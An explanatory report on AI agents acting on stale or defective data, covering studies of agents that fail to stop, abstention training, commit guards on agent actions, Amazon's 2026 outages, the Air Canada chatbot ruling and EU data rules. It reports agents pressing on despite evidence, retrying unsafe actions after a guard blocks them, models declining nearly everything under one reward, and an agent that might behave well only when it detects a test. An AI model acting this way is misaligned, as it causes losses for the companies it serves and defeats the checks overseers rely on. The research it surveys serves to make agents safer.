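Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. AgentCheck used GPT-4.1 mini and other inexpensive models, and the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in AgentAbstain were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The coding study included GPT-5.6, but much of the failure to stop came from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra never reached the step limit, even without the handover tool. With the tool, they stopped within about four calls of having the evidence. In the study of failing sources, Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that partly stopped in response to the evidence without help.

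*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on 656 cases involving actions such as refunds and record updates. In some cases, the model only read a description and said whether an action should go ahead, be blocked or wait. In others, it had to investigate with tools, discover that it should not act, and hold back.

| Model | Judged a described action correctly | Investigated and then held back |
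|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5% | 65.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9% | 72.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.7% | 34.3% |

The two columns use different cases, and the second includes harmless failures, such as when an agent refuses a refund before looking up the charge and no money moves. The low numbers therefore do not mean that Claude Opus 5 took a wrong action in 37% of cases, but they do suggest that a model's answers to written scenarios overstate how well it will handle the same decision at work. When agents were supposed to act, they sometimes acted before establishing the facts, for example by refunding one charge based on another's details. Once they had the right evidence, they usually carried out a single action correctly.

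The most encouraging result for late 2026 comes from the reservation test by Zhao and colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra always held back when a search result showed a second booking. The test covered only one kind of ambiguity, and the sign of it was obvious. Stale prices and conflicting documents seldom give such a clear signal, so it is too early to assume that these models would hold back as reliably in those cases.

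### Why agents carry on

Chen and colleagues attribute the persistence to training that rewards models for completing tasks. Some of AgentAbstain's results fit this explanation. From DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro, the ability to tell the two kinds of task apart barely changed (*d*′ rose from 1.27 to 1.32), while the bias toward acting grew (*c* rose from 0.49 to 0.76). Liu and colleagues say this pattern is to be expected from training that rewards action. They also cite AbstentionBench, an earlier test with unanswerable questions, in which training models to reason reduced abstention by 24%.

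However, none of the new studies trained the same model two ways, so they cannot isolate the effect of training. Other developers' models changed in the opposite direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than Gemini 3 Flash at telling when to act from when to stop, and it leaned less toward acting. If rewards for completion cause the problem, developers can apparently offset their effect.

Another possible explanation is that agents have no acceptable way to stop. The coding study counts against this, because its agents could always end a run and mark the result as unverified. AgentAbstain's agents could also refuse or ask a question. The handover-tool study added a more explicit way to stop and instructions making clear that an unfinished task was acceptable. It introduced both at once, so it does not show which mattered more. Even with both, Qwen3-Coder-30B used the tool in only 19.7% of the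 runs that called for it.

Agents may also defer to their tools, which would explain why they miss defects better than why they continue after noticing one. Deference would explain why agents repeated the 2011 census figure and accepted a verification tool's approval of data it had not really checked. It cannot explain why agents kept querying a source after calling its results useless, or why GPT-5.5 canceled a booking after five verification errors.

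A company can check its agents' logs to see whether they overlook stale data or notice it and act anyway. If an agent never mentions the date on an old price, the company can make the date more prominent or tell the agent to check it. If the agent notes that the price is old and orders anyway, another reminder about dates will probably do little, because the agent already has that information.

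## Where a check can be placed

A company that cannot rely on its agents to stop can correct records before an agent reads them, train or instruct the model to doubt what it reads, or have a program check the evidence and the current state just before an action takes effect.

Any of these approaches could have stopped the filter order. Someone could have asked the supplier for its current price list and loaded it. A more skeptical agent could have asked a buyer whether the January list was still current before ordering in June. A program could have rejected any order based on a list more than 90 days old. But each approach misses some defects, even when a company carries it out well.

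| Defect | Correcting records | A more doubtful model | A check before the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody loaded the supplier's new price list | Fixes it, if someone asks the supplier | Can help if the model sees the list's date | Stops the order if the list is over an age limit |
| A copy missed last night's update | Fixes it | Can help if the model sees the copy's date | Catches it by querying the system of record |
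| One customer has two unlinked records | Fixes it | Can help if the model finds both | Catches it only if the check searches for duplicates |
| Two documents contradict each other | Fixes it, if someone finds out which is right | Can help if the model retrieves both | Catches it if the check compares them |
| A price changes after the agent reads it | Comes too late | Cannot help unless the agent reads it again | Catches it, if someone has recorded the change |
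| Goods are in the database but not on the shelf | Fixes it, if someone counts them | Cannot tell which goods are missing | Misses it |

### Correcting the records

Correcting a record at the source helps every agent, program and employee that uses it. Many advocates of this approach sell data-management software, but research on shop inventories provides independent evidence. TU Darmstadt's *Inventory inaccuracy in retailing* reports that retailers' systems often have the wrong stock count for more than half of their products. When someone steals or breaks an item, usually nobody records it.

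Rekik and Syntetos measured the effect of fixing such errors in a three-year project with seven of Europe's largest retailers. They compared stores that counted their stock with control stores that did not, and found that correcting the records raised sales by 4 to 8%. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2026) covers 24,000 products in 11 stores and reports that a stock count raised a store's sales by 11%. The entire gain came from products for which the system showed more stock than the store had, probably because software does not reorder a product that it lists as available, so the shelf stays empty. An AI agent in charge of reordering would make the same mistake.

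Counting all stock is expensive, but a company can choose where to start. A study of more than 1.3 million stock audits at six large grocers found that many errors in stock records are predictable (Cardiff University, 2026).

Banks show how slowly records improve even under pressure from regulators. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published principles for the data that banks use to measure risk, including its accuracy, completeness and timeliness. By the committee's 2023 review, only two of 31 major banks fully complied, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. The Asian Banker notes that banks had been expected to comply seven years earlier. The committee was still discussing the banks' difficulties in *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026). The principles also cover governance,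 so a bank can fall short of them even if most of its data is correct.

Part of the difficulty is organizational. Practitioners interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues described teams that each own one data source, model or check, while nobody owns the chain that connects them. A defect can therefore pass through several stages that each look correct.

Corrected records also start to go out of date immediately, so the company has to keep updating them. Companies can catch some new problems by comparing documents at upload, as Zahweh and colleagues do, but this misses any document that never reaches the system, such as the supplier's email.

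### Training the model to doubt

A model can react to a problem nobody anticipated, such as a remark in an email that a price is about to rise. No cleaning schedule or fixed rule covers every such case, so it matters how far training can improve a model's judgment.

Training has worked fairly well when the conflicting evidence is in the model's input. *ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained three small open models on questions whose documents contradicted one another or the model's own knowledge. Each model tried every question five times, and the training reinforced the attempts that reached the right answer. When a model was learning less from one kind of conflict, it got extra attempts at the questions of that kind it had failed.

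They then used a second set of questions that were not used in training, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct one. Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.7 after training with the extra attempts, 53.3 after similar training without them, and 40.5 with a method that adjusts a model's word choices without training it.

Models can also learn to decline. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *r* for declining. Answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the agent's probability of being right is greater than *r*. Using a fixed *r* was risky. With *r* = 0.05, an agent without preparatory training ended up declining 99.9% of questions. Early in training, it seldom found the right answer, so declining was probably the surest way to get any reward.

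Their solution was to set the reward separately for each question, based on how often the model had answered it correctly before this training. The most successful version started from

*r* = 1 − *p*^0.2

If the model had been right 30% of the time, *r* is 0.21 and answering is the better choice. At 10%, *r* is 0.37 and declining is better. The training then adjusted *r* whenever the agent declined much more or less often than expected. For an agent that had first learned from examples, wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 28%, while correct answers fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

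This tradeoff is good for a company that would rather have no answer than a wrong one. But the agent learned to decline questions it found hard, and an order at a stale price is not hard. The agent finds a price, the arithmetic works, and nothing distinguishes the order from the hundreds with a correct price.

Training against false tool results, which is closer to the problem of stale data, has been less successful. In their search test, Yang and colleagues slightly reduced the adoption of false results, but accuracy on correct results fell by 1.7 points. When they instead rewarded models for right answers, two of the three models adopted false results more often than before. These experiments used small or medium-sized open models, and a large developer might do better. Even so, training cannot give a model the date of a price when the tool does not return it.

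Instructions have the same limit, and they do little about data that changes between an agent's reading it and acting on it. Lilienthal and Hong rewrote users' requests to discourage plans with a gap between these two steps, but the number of risky plans fell only from 55 to 53. Combining the two tool calls into one shortened the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

### Commit guards

A commit guard closes that gap by rechecking the data as the action takes effect. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, used a system called ShiftGuard to compare three kinds of guard. One of their tasks is to promote a snapshot, which means putting a saved copy of a dataset into use:

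1. The agent reads the snapshot's record. The snapshot has passed validation, nobody has promoted it yet, company policy allows the promotion, and the record is at version 17.
2. The agent proposes to promote it.
3. Before the promotion takes effect, another program changes something.
4. The guard reads the current state and decides whether the promotion can go ahead.

In step 3, either a failed validation or a harmless audit note would move the record to version 18. The first guard blocks the action after any change, including one outside the record. The second blocks it if the record's version has changed. The third ignores the version and tests the safety condition directly, checking that the snapshot is valid, intact, permitted and not yet promoted.

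| What changed | Any-change guard | Version guard | Safety-condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation failed, version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Someone added an audit note, version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A log elsewhere confirmed that no earlier promotion took effect, still version 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Zheng and colleagues had three small language models propose actions in 16 kinds of task, such as restarting jobs, deleting files and granting access. They saved each proposal and ran it through every guard, so any difference in outcome came from the guard. No guard let through an unsafe write when the safety condition covered the hazard. The any-change guard blocked all of the harmless changes, the version guard blocked 80% and the safety-condition guard blocked none.

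The 80% reflects the design of the test, in which four out of five harmless changes altered the record's version. In a company, the share would depend on how often people and programs edit a record for unrelated reasons. A version guard would often interfere needlessly with work on a customer record that five departments update, but might rarely do so on a supplier's bank account.

The guard also has to check the record and write to it in a single database step, because otherwise the record could change again in between. Many older business tools do not support this, and a program around such a tool can shorten the time between the check and the write but not eliminate it.

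### Why the model cannot supply the check

A version guard needs the version number of the record the agent read, and models sometimes get this number wrong when they supply it in a tool call. Suppose the agent read version 17, a failed validation moved the record to version 18, and the model wrote 18 in its request. The guard would compare 18 with 18 and allow the promotion. Unsafe writes got through at a rate of 4.9% when the models supplied the version numbers, and none got through when the surrounding software kept the number from the original read.

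In tests by Zheng and colleagues, a model's stated confidence was a poor guide to which proposals needed a check. They asked three models how confident they were and measured how well the answers separated safe proposals from unsafe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.41 and 0.57. Asking a model several times and seeing whether its answers agreed worked no better than choosing proposals to check at random.

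Larger models may be better at judging their own answers, but their confidence can reflect only what is in their context. If the validation fails a second after the agent reads the record, neither the context nor the confidence changes. Telling the models to consider outdated data and simultaneous changes did not alter the rate of unsafe proposals for two of the three models. The third made somewhat fewer unsafe proposals, mainly because it declined more often, but it also completed fewer tasks safely.

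A blocked agent may try again. After the version guard blocked an action and the agent received a fresh reading, the agent did so in 44% of cases, and 32% of those new attempts were unsafe. The fresh reading often omitted the same fact as the first one. The guard therefore has to check every attempt, and should report which condition failed so that the agent can change its plan.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

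The safety-condition guard depends on someone listing every condition. To test this, Zheng and colleagues prepared five hazards that their conditions did not cover:

- Someone had already promoted a newer snapshot.
- The approval for granting a user access had expired.
- A new job had started using a file that the agent was about to delete.
- The shared quota for computing capacity had run out.
- Another program had started replacing the same password or key.

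All five got past the safety-condition guard. The two coarser guards stopped three of them, even though nobody had specified what they should detect. The other two were probably the new job and the exhausted quota, which the database stores in separate tables.

The choice of guard therefore depends on the action. For a small order that the company can cancel, testing a few known conditions and letting harmless changes pass is reasonable. For a large payment, an unexplained change to the supplier's record is a good reason for human review, even if every listed condition still holds.

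*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a system called ATR. A change triggers a recheck of the conditions that depend on it, and the result determines what happens next. In the paper's example, an agent has proposed an £80 refund for a defective product. The refund is within the £100 limit and is waiting for approval.

| Change while the refund waits | Result |
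|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Update the name and continue |
| The refund limit drops to £90 | Continue |
| A correction shows that the product was not defective | Reconsider the refund |
| The refund limit drops to £50 | Block |
| Another worker pays the refund | Block |

ATR gave the intended result in all 210,000 runs. The runs repeated only 15 cases, and the developers wrote both the conditions and the right answers, so the results show that the program works as designed.

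A guard that checked only whether the order record had changed missed a change to the refund policy in all 100 attempts, because the policy was in another record. When the final step also checked the policy's version, it blocked all 100. In another test, Lyu and colleagues randomly deleted the link between a refund and the one fact that should have stopped it. Deleting 5% of these links caused the system to approve about 5% of the unsafe actions.

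A company can reduce this risk by linking a decision to everything the agent read. This causes more rechecks, but the company will notice if any fact the agent used changes. Linking does not help if the decision depends on a fact the agent never read, such as a quota.

*Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) proposes a similar record of what each decision depends on, so that the agent can be told about relevant new information before a decision is carried out. For example, if a price changed while an order was waiting for approval, the agent could learn of the change and prepare a new order.

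None of these guards would have stopped the filter order. The price on file was €18.40 when the agent read it and still €18.40 when the agent ordered, so nothing had changed. Catching it requires a rule about age, such as the 90-day limit, or metadata checks like those in Besanson's gate. *Data Facts* (2026) tested a rule that rejects data once a set time has passed since its last update. Wrong decisions fell from 37.6% to 8.8%. The rest involved data that had changed before its time was up. (The paper's figures are not entirely consistent. Its counts imply that the rule caught 88% of stale data, but it reports 77%.)

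### Recording what the agent read

A gate can reject an old price only if the system recorded the price's date. In the November 2026 research agenda *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, Zhang generalizes this into an argument about which part of a system should be responsible for which facts.

The main example is a question about how many accounts could be reached from a certain account during March, based on the database as it stood on March 1. The tool returns the first 100 rows and reports a total of 343. On March 10 someone corrects an error in the data, and the saved answer later goes into a fraud report. Zhang lists nine obligations for the agent's work.

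| Obligation | In the example | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The query matches the user's meaning | "During March" is when the connection existed, not when someone recorded it | The user |
| The plan is valid | The account number comes from a lookup | A program |
| The query runs correctly | It uses the data as of March 1 | The data system |
| The result comes with its conditions | The tool returned 100 of 343 rows | The data system |
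| The claim follows from the result | "343" follows and "100" does not | A program, given the total |
| The agent answers, asks or declines as the doubt requires | It asks about "during March" if the two meanings give different totals | The model, with evidence from the system |
| The answer is still valid when someone uses it | The correction on March 10 flags the saved answer | The data system, if it kept the history |
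| The agent changes its answer only on evidence | "Are you sure it isn't 100?" changes nothing | The model, with evidence from the system |
| Actions are authorized and traceable | The agent files the report once, with its sources | Access controls and transaction software |

When a data system runs a query, it should record which version of the data the query read and whether the result was complete, because this information is available where the query runs. If the tool does not return this information, it will not be in the model's context, and the model cannot recover it through better reasoning. The agent cannot always find out later by repeating the query, because the data may have changed, the tool may not allow it, or the repeat may require too many resources.

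A program can use the record to work out what the agent can justifiably claim. Suppose 12 of the 100 returned accounts are in Ohio. Anywhere from none to all of the other 243 could also be in Ohio, so the full result contains between 12 and 255 Ohio accounts. An agent that reports 12 is giving only the minimum. Without the total of 343, the program could not set an upper limit.

"Cannot reconstruct" is slightly too strong for some cases. A capable agent that receives exactly 100 rows may suspect a limit and ask for the next page. But if the database has overwritten the March 1 data, no later query will recover it.

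In the reservation test by Zhao and colleagues, one additional number from the tool was enough to make newer models hold back, which supports the argument. Zhang goes further and wants software to enforce such conditions, because a model can ignore them. The newer models in Zhao's test held back without enforcement, but the agents that presented 2011 census figures as current had the date and ignored it.

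### How well the argument holds up

The data system can record the wrong metadata. If a software migration stamps every price with the migration date, a five-month-old price list passes the age rule. Zhang acknowledges that each guarantee depends on trusted components, including the adapters that describe a result to the rest of the system. Storing the metadata where the agent cannot edit it protects against tampering by the agent, but not against a careless import or a clerk who types the wrong date. The company could check the dates on a sample of prices against the supplier's documents.

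The system flags a saved answer only if it recorded that the answer depended on the corrected data, so missing conditions are a problem here too. Zhang proposes recording more dependencies than necessary and marking an answer as possibly stale whenever one of them changes. If the system cannot determine whether an answer is current, it should report the answer's status as unknown. This is safer than assuming the answer is current, but people may stop reading the warnings if most are unnecessary.

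Checks vary widely in the resources they need. ATR typically took about 11 millionths of a second to recheck a decision, not counting the time to fetch data over a network. In a calculation, Zheng and colleagues assumed that an unsafe write was ten times as bad as an unfinished task. Under that assumption, testing the safety condition remained slightly better than blocking on version changes, even if each test took four times the resources. Finding the exact total behind a 100-row page can take as much work as running the whole query, and keeping old versions takes storage. Checks also stop some useful work. Zhang cites a secure agent design that completed 77% of a set of test tasks, compared with 84% without the protection.

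None of these figures include the labor of writing the conditions and keeping them up to date. A company with thousands of business rules could not do this work for every action at once. It would make sense to start with payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo, and to give the agent a way to hand over a task when a check fails.

The argument fails for facts that no system recorded. In the filter case, a perfect record would show that the agent read the whole January price list from the system of record on June 3, and that nobody had changed the list since. The order would still be wrong, and only someone who asked the supplier or found the email could have known that.

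Even after the €23.10 invoice arrived, the company could use the record to find every other order that relied on the January list. It could then cancel those that had not shipped and load the new prices before the agent ordered again.

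## Whether this is misbehavior, and who answers for it

Once the company has dealt with the orders that relied on the January list, someone will probably ask whether the agent misbehaved. Three kinds of agent could have caused the same €840 loss:

- An agent with bad aims pursues a goal the company did not give it. It might favor the first supplier and order there whatever the price.
- A careless agent pursues the right goal but ignores evidence or skips a check worth making. It might see that the list dates from January and order anyway.
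- A misled agent takes due care and still goes wrong, because neither its evidence nor any reasonable check would have exposed the error.

Under the stopping rule, an agent fails to take due care if it skips a check that costs less than the expected loss. American law has a similar test, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in a 1947 case about a sunken barge. Under his test, people are negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The filter order needed a check by either test. The agent was careless if it could have asked and did not, but the company was careless if it gave the agent no way to ask.

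### The hidden-source argument

Data defects are arguably a hidden source of misbehavior. The agent did what the company asked, and the harm came from a record that gave no sign of being wrong. A review of the agent's reasoning would find no error, so the company would not learn why its agent makes bad decisions.

Whether the agent did what the company asked depends on how literally we read the request. The agent chose the supplier with the lower price on file, but the company wanted the one that would actually charge less. In the credit case, too, the agent kept Northgate within its limit only according to record 5873.

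The record caused the harm in the sense that a correct price would have led to a different order. But the loss also depended on the tool returning the price without its date and the company letting the agent order without a check. Blaming the record makes sense if it is the easiest thing to fix, but that doesn't excuse the people who built the tool or set the agent's permissions.

The claim that the record showed no sign of a problem is the weakest part of the argument. The AgentCheck agents that repeated an old census figure could see its year, and in most of the AgentAbstain failures that Liu and colleagues traced, the agent had already received the result that should have stopped it. Besanson's models had no sign, but only because the test withheld the dates. In a company, a sign hidden from the agent may still have been visible to the developer who wrote the tool. An agent can also know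 that prices go out of date, which is reason enough to check a large order.

Reading the agent's reasoning would sometimes reveal a lot. Yang and colleagues found that a model sometimes mentioned the correct answer in its reasoning before giving the wrong one. The transcripts of Besanson's pilot, however, gave no usable warning of stale prices. A reviewer could still have noticed that the agent never checked how old a price was, but looking for a bad motive would not have revealed this.

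The argument also depends on what "misbehavior" means. If the record showed no sign of error and no check was worth making, the agent was misled, and most people would not call that misbehavior. If there was a sign, the agent was careless, and the cause is no longer hidden. A defender of the argument could use "misbehavior" for any action the company would not have wanted. The conclusion would then hold for cases like Besanson's, but training the agent to behave better would not help, because the fault is in the record or the tool.

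### What an investigator would need

To tell the three kinds of agent apart, an investigator needs the agent's instructions and the exact tool results it received, including any dates. Today's database may not show what the agent saw, since someone may have overwritten the old price. The investigator also needs to know what else the agent could have opened. Missing the supplier's email is careless if the agent could search the buyer's mailbox, but not if it had no access.

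The investigator could then rerun the task with one thing changed, as AgentCheck does.

| Change in the rerun | Agent with bad aims | Careless agent | Misled agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first supplier's price is correct (€23.10) | Still orders from the first supplier | Orders from the second | Orders from the second |
| The price is still €18.40, but the tool also returns its date and a notice of a newer list | Orders from the first supplier | Orders from the first supplier | Looks for the new price or asks |

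One rerun is not enough, because a model may respond differently each time. If the agent asks about the newer list in seven of ten reruns, it is usually careful, but the original order may have been an exception. An agent with bad aims might also behave well if it recognizes the rerun as a test. Asking the agent why it placed the order adds little, since it answers after the event and may give a plausible reason that played no part in the choice.

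### Amazon's outdated wiki

Descriptions of the same event can differ widely, as they did for the outages on Amazon's retail website in early March 2026. According to NDTV, which relied on Business Insider's report of internal documents, a fault on March 2 showed customers wrong delivery times and led to about 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI assistant Q was one of the triggers. On March 5, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change without going through the formal approval process.

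The Financial Times reported that Amazon had asked engineers to attend a March 10 "deep dive" into the outages (*Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*). A briefing note described a "trend of incidents", listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, and mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". The note did not specify which incidents the meeting would cover. Citing the Financial Times, Roytburg (2026) adds in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

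Amazon disputed the reporting in a public statement, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Yet Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting a user error spread further than it should have.

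Amazon did not say which outage this was. The headline of Roytburg's article links the old wiki to the website crash, but the internal documents attribute the large outage of March 5 to the skipped approval process. Q's reported role makes March 2 the likelier date, although an engineer could have both followed bad advice and skipped the approval on March 5.

Each way of describing the incident selects a different cause.

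| Description | Assumed cause | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| AI caused the outage | The tool gave wrong advice | Restrict or improve the tool |
| The wiki caused it | Nobody updated or removed an old page | Maintain internal documents |
| The engineer caused it | A person acted on advice without verifying it | Train staff and review their changes |
| Amazon's systems caused it | One mistake could affect too many customers | Limit how far a change can spread |

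All four can be true at once, because better work at any of these points might have prevented or limited the outage. "Unrelated to AI" is therefore too strong if it means that the tool contributed nothing. Amazon also has an interest in playing down the role of AI, since it sells AI tools and planned $200 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). But a headline about "AI-related outages" suggests that AI contributed more than one piece of bad advice.

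Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* calls the incident a "wiki hallucination" and attributes it to language models' lack of understanding. That goes beyond what Amazon disclosed. A tool that accurately repeats an outdated page is not hallucinating. Amazon's word "inferred" could mean that the page contained the wrong instruction or that the tool drew a conclusion the page did not support. In the second case, updating the wiki might not have helped.

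How much the AI tool mattered depends on what the engineer would have done with the wiki alone. Someone who opens a wiki page can usually see when it was last edited, and may know the colleague who wrote it. If the tool passed on the advice without the date, the engineer had one less reason to doubt it. But if the engineer would have trusted the page anyway, the tool only made the bad advice easier to find.

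In any case, a person took the action here, whereas Buy for Me itself acted on stale data when it ordered discontinued products. Having a person between the advice and the action did not prevent the error.

Amazon's response is also in dispute. According to the Financial Times, the briefing note required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. NDTV describes a 90-day program that requires two people to review every code change to about 335 important systems. These accounts are partly consistent if the new reviews apply to all changes, with or without AI. But a reviewer would catch advice from an old wiki page only if they knew the page was out of date or checked.

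### Air Canada's chatbot

A customer may not have to show which of these causes led to their loss. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36, applied within the 90 days, and did not get the reduced fare.

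In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia, the Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled largely in Moffatt's favor. It calculated that the two tickets should have cost C$979.48 and awarded Moffatt the C$650.88 overpaid, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

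This may not be a case of stale data, because the tribunal never established why the chatbot was wrong. The evidence showed only that the chatbot and the web page contradicted each other. Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked, though an employee admitted that it had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The chatbot may have had an old version of the policy, but someone could also have written the answer incorrectly from the start, or a language model could have invented the rule.

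Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care. A company could therefore be liable for an agent's wrong answer if the answer came from records the company had neglected. A company that can show how it keeps its policies current and what its agent read would have a better defense than Air Canada, which did not submit the relevant part of its contract terms.

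The decision carries limited weight because it does not come from a court, as Business Law Today points out. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) sees it as a small step beyond earlier law, which already held companies liable for their pre-programmed tools.

### Duties to keep data accurate

European law also regulates data quality directly, but the rules cover less company data than one might expect.

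| Rule | Data it covers | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 5(1)(d) | Personal data | Accurate and, where necessary, up to date | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Data for training, validating and testing high-risk AI systems | Relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete | December 2027 or August 2028 |
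| AI Act, Article 26(4) | Input data that the company using a high-risk system controls | Relevant and sufficiently representative | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The GDPR comes closest to imposing a duty to correct stale records. A company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct personal data that are inaccurate for the purpose at hand, whether a clerk or an agent uses them. A customer's old address can therefore stay in the delivery history but should not be the destination of the next parcel. The rule covers only information about identifiable people, so it applies if a company merges the records of two men named John Miller, but it doesn't cover the price of a filter cartridge or Northgate's credit limit.

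Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data that developers use to build and test a high-risk system, or only the testing data if they build it without training a model. It therefore doesn't normally cover records that an agent looks up while working, such as a price list. A summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page extends the requirements to all datasets used in high-risk systems, but the summary is not legally binding.

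Article 26(4) is more relevant because it applies to deployers, the organizations that use an AI system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act defines input data as data that a system receives or directly acquires and bases its output on. This seems to include records fetched by a tool. But the paragraph, as given in the European Commission's *Article 26*, does not mention the data's accuracy or age. A lawyer could argue that a superseded record is not "relevant" to a decision made today, but the wording does not settle the question.

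Both articles cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. An agent that orders filters would ordinarily fall outside them, and the company would bear the €840 loss itself.

Neither article applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and personal credit, and from August 2, 2028 to systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

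Article 26 will also require deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. It does not require the logs to include each record the agent read, with its date and version, so a company could keep the required logs and still be unable to tell whether its agent mishandled accurate data or acted on bad data.
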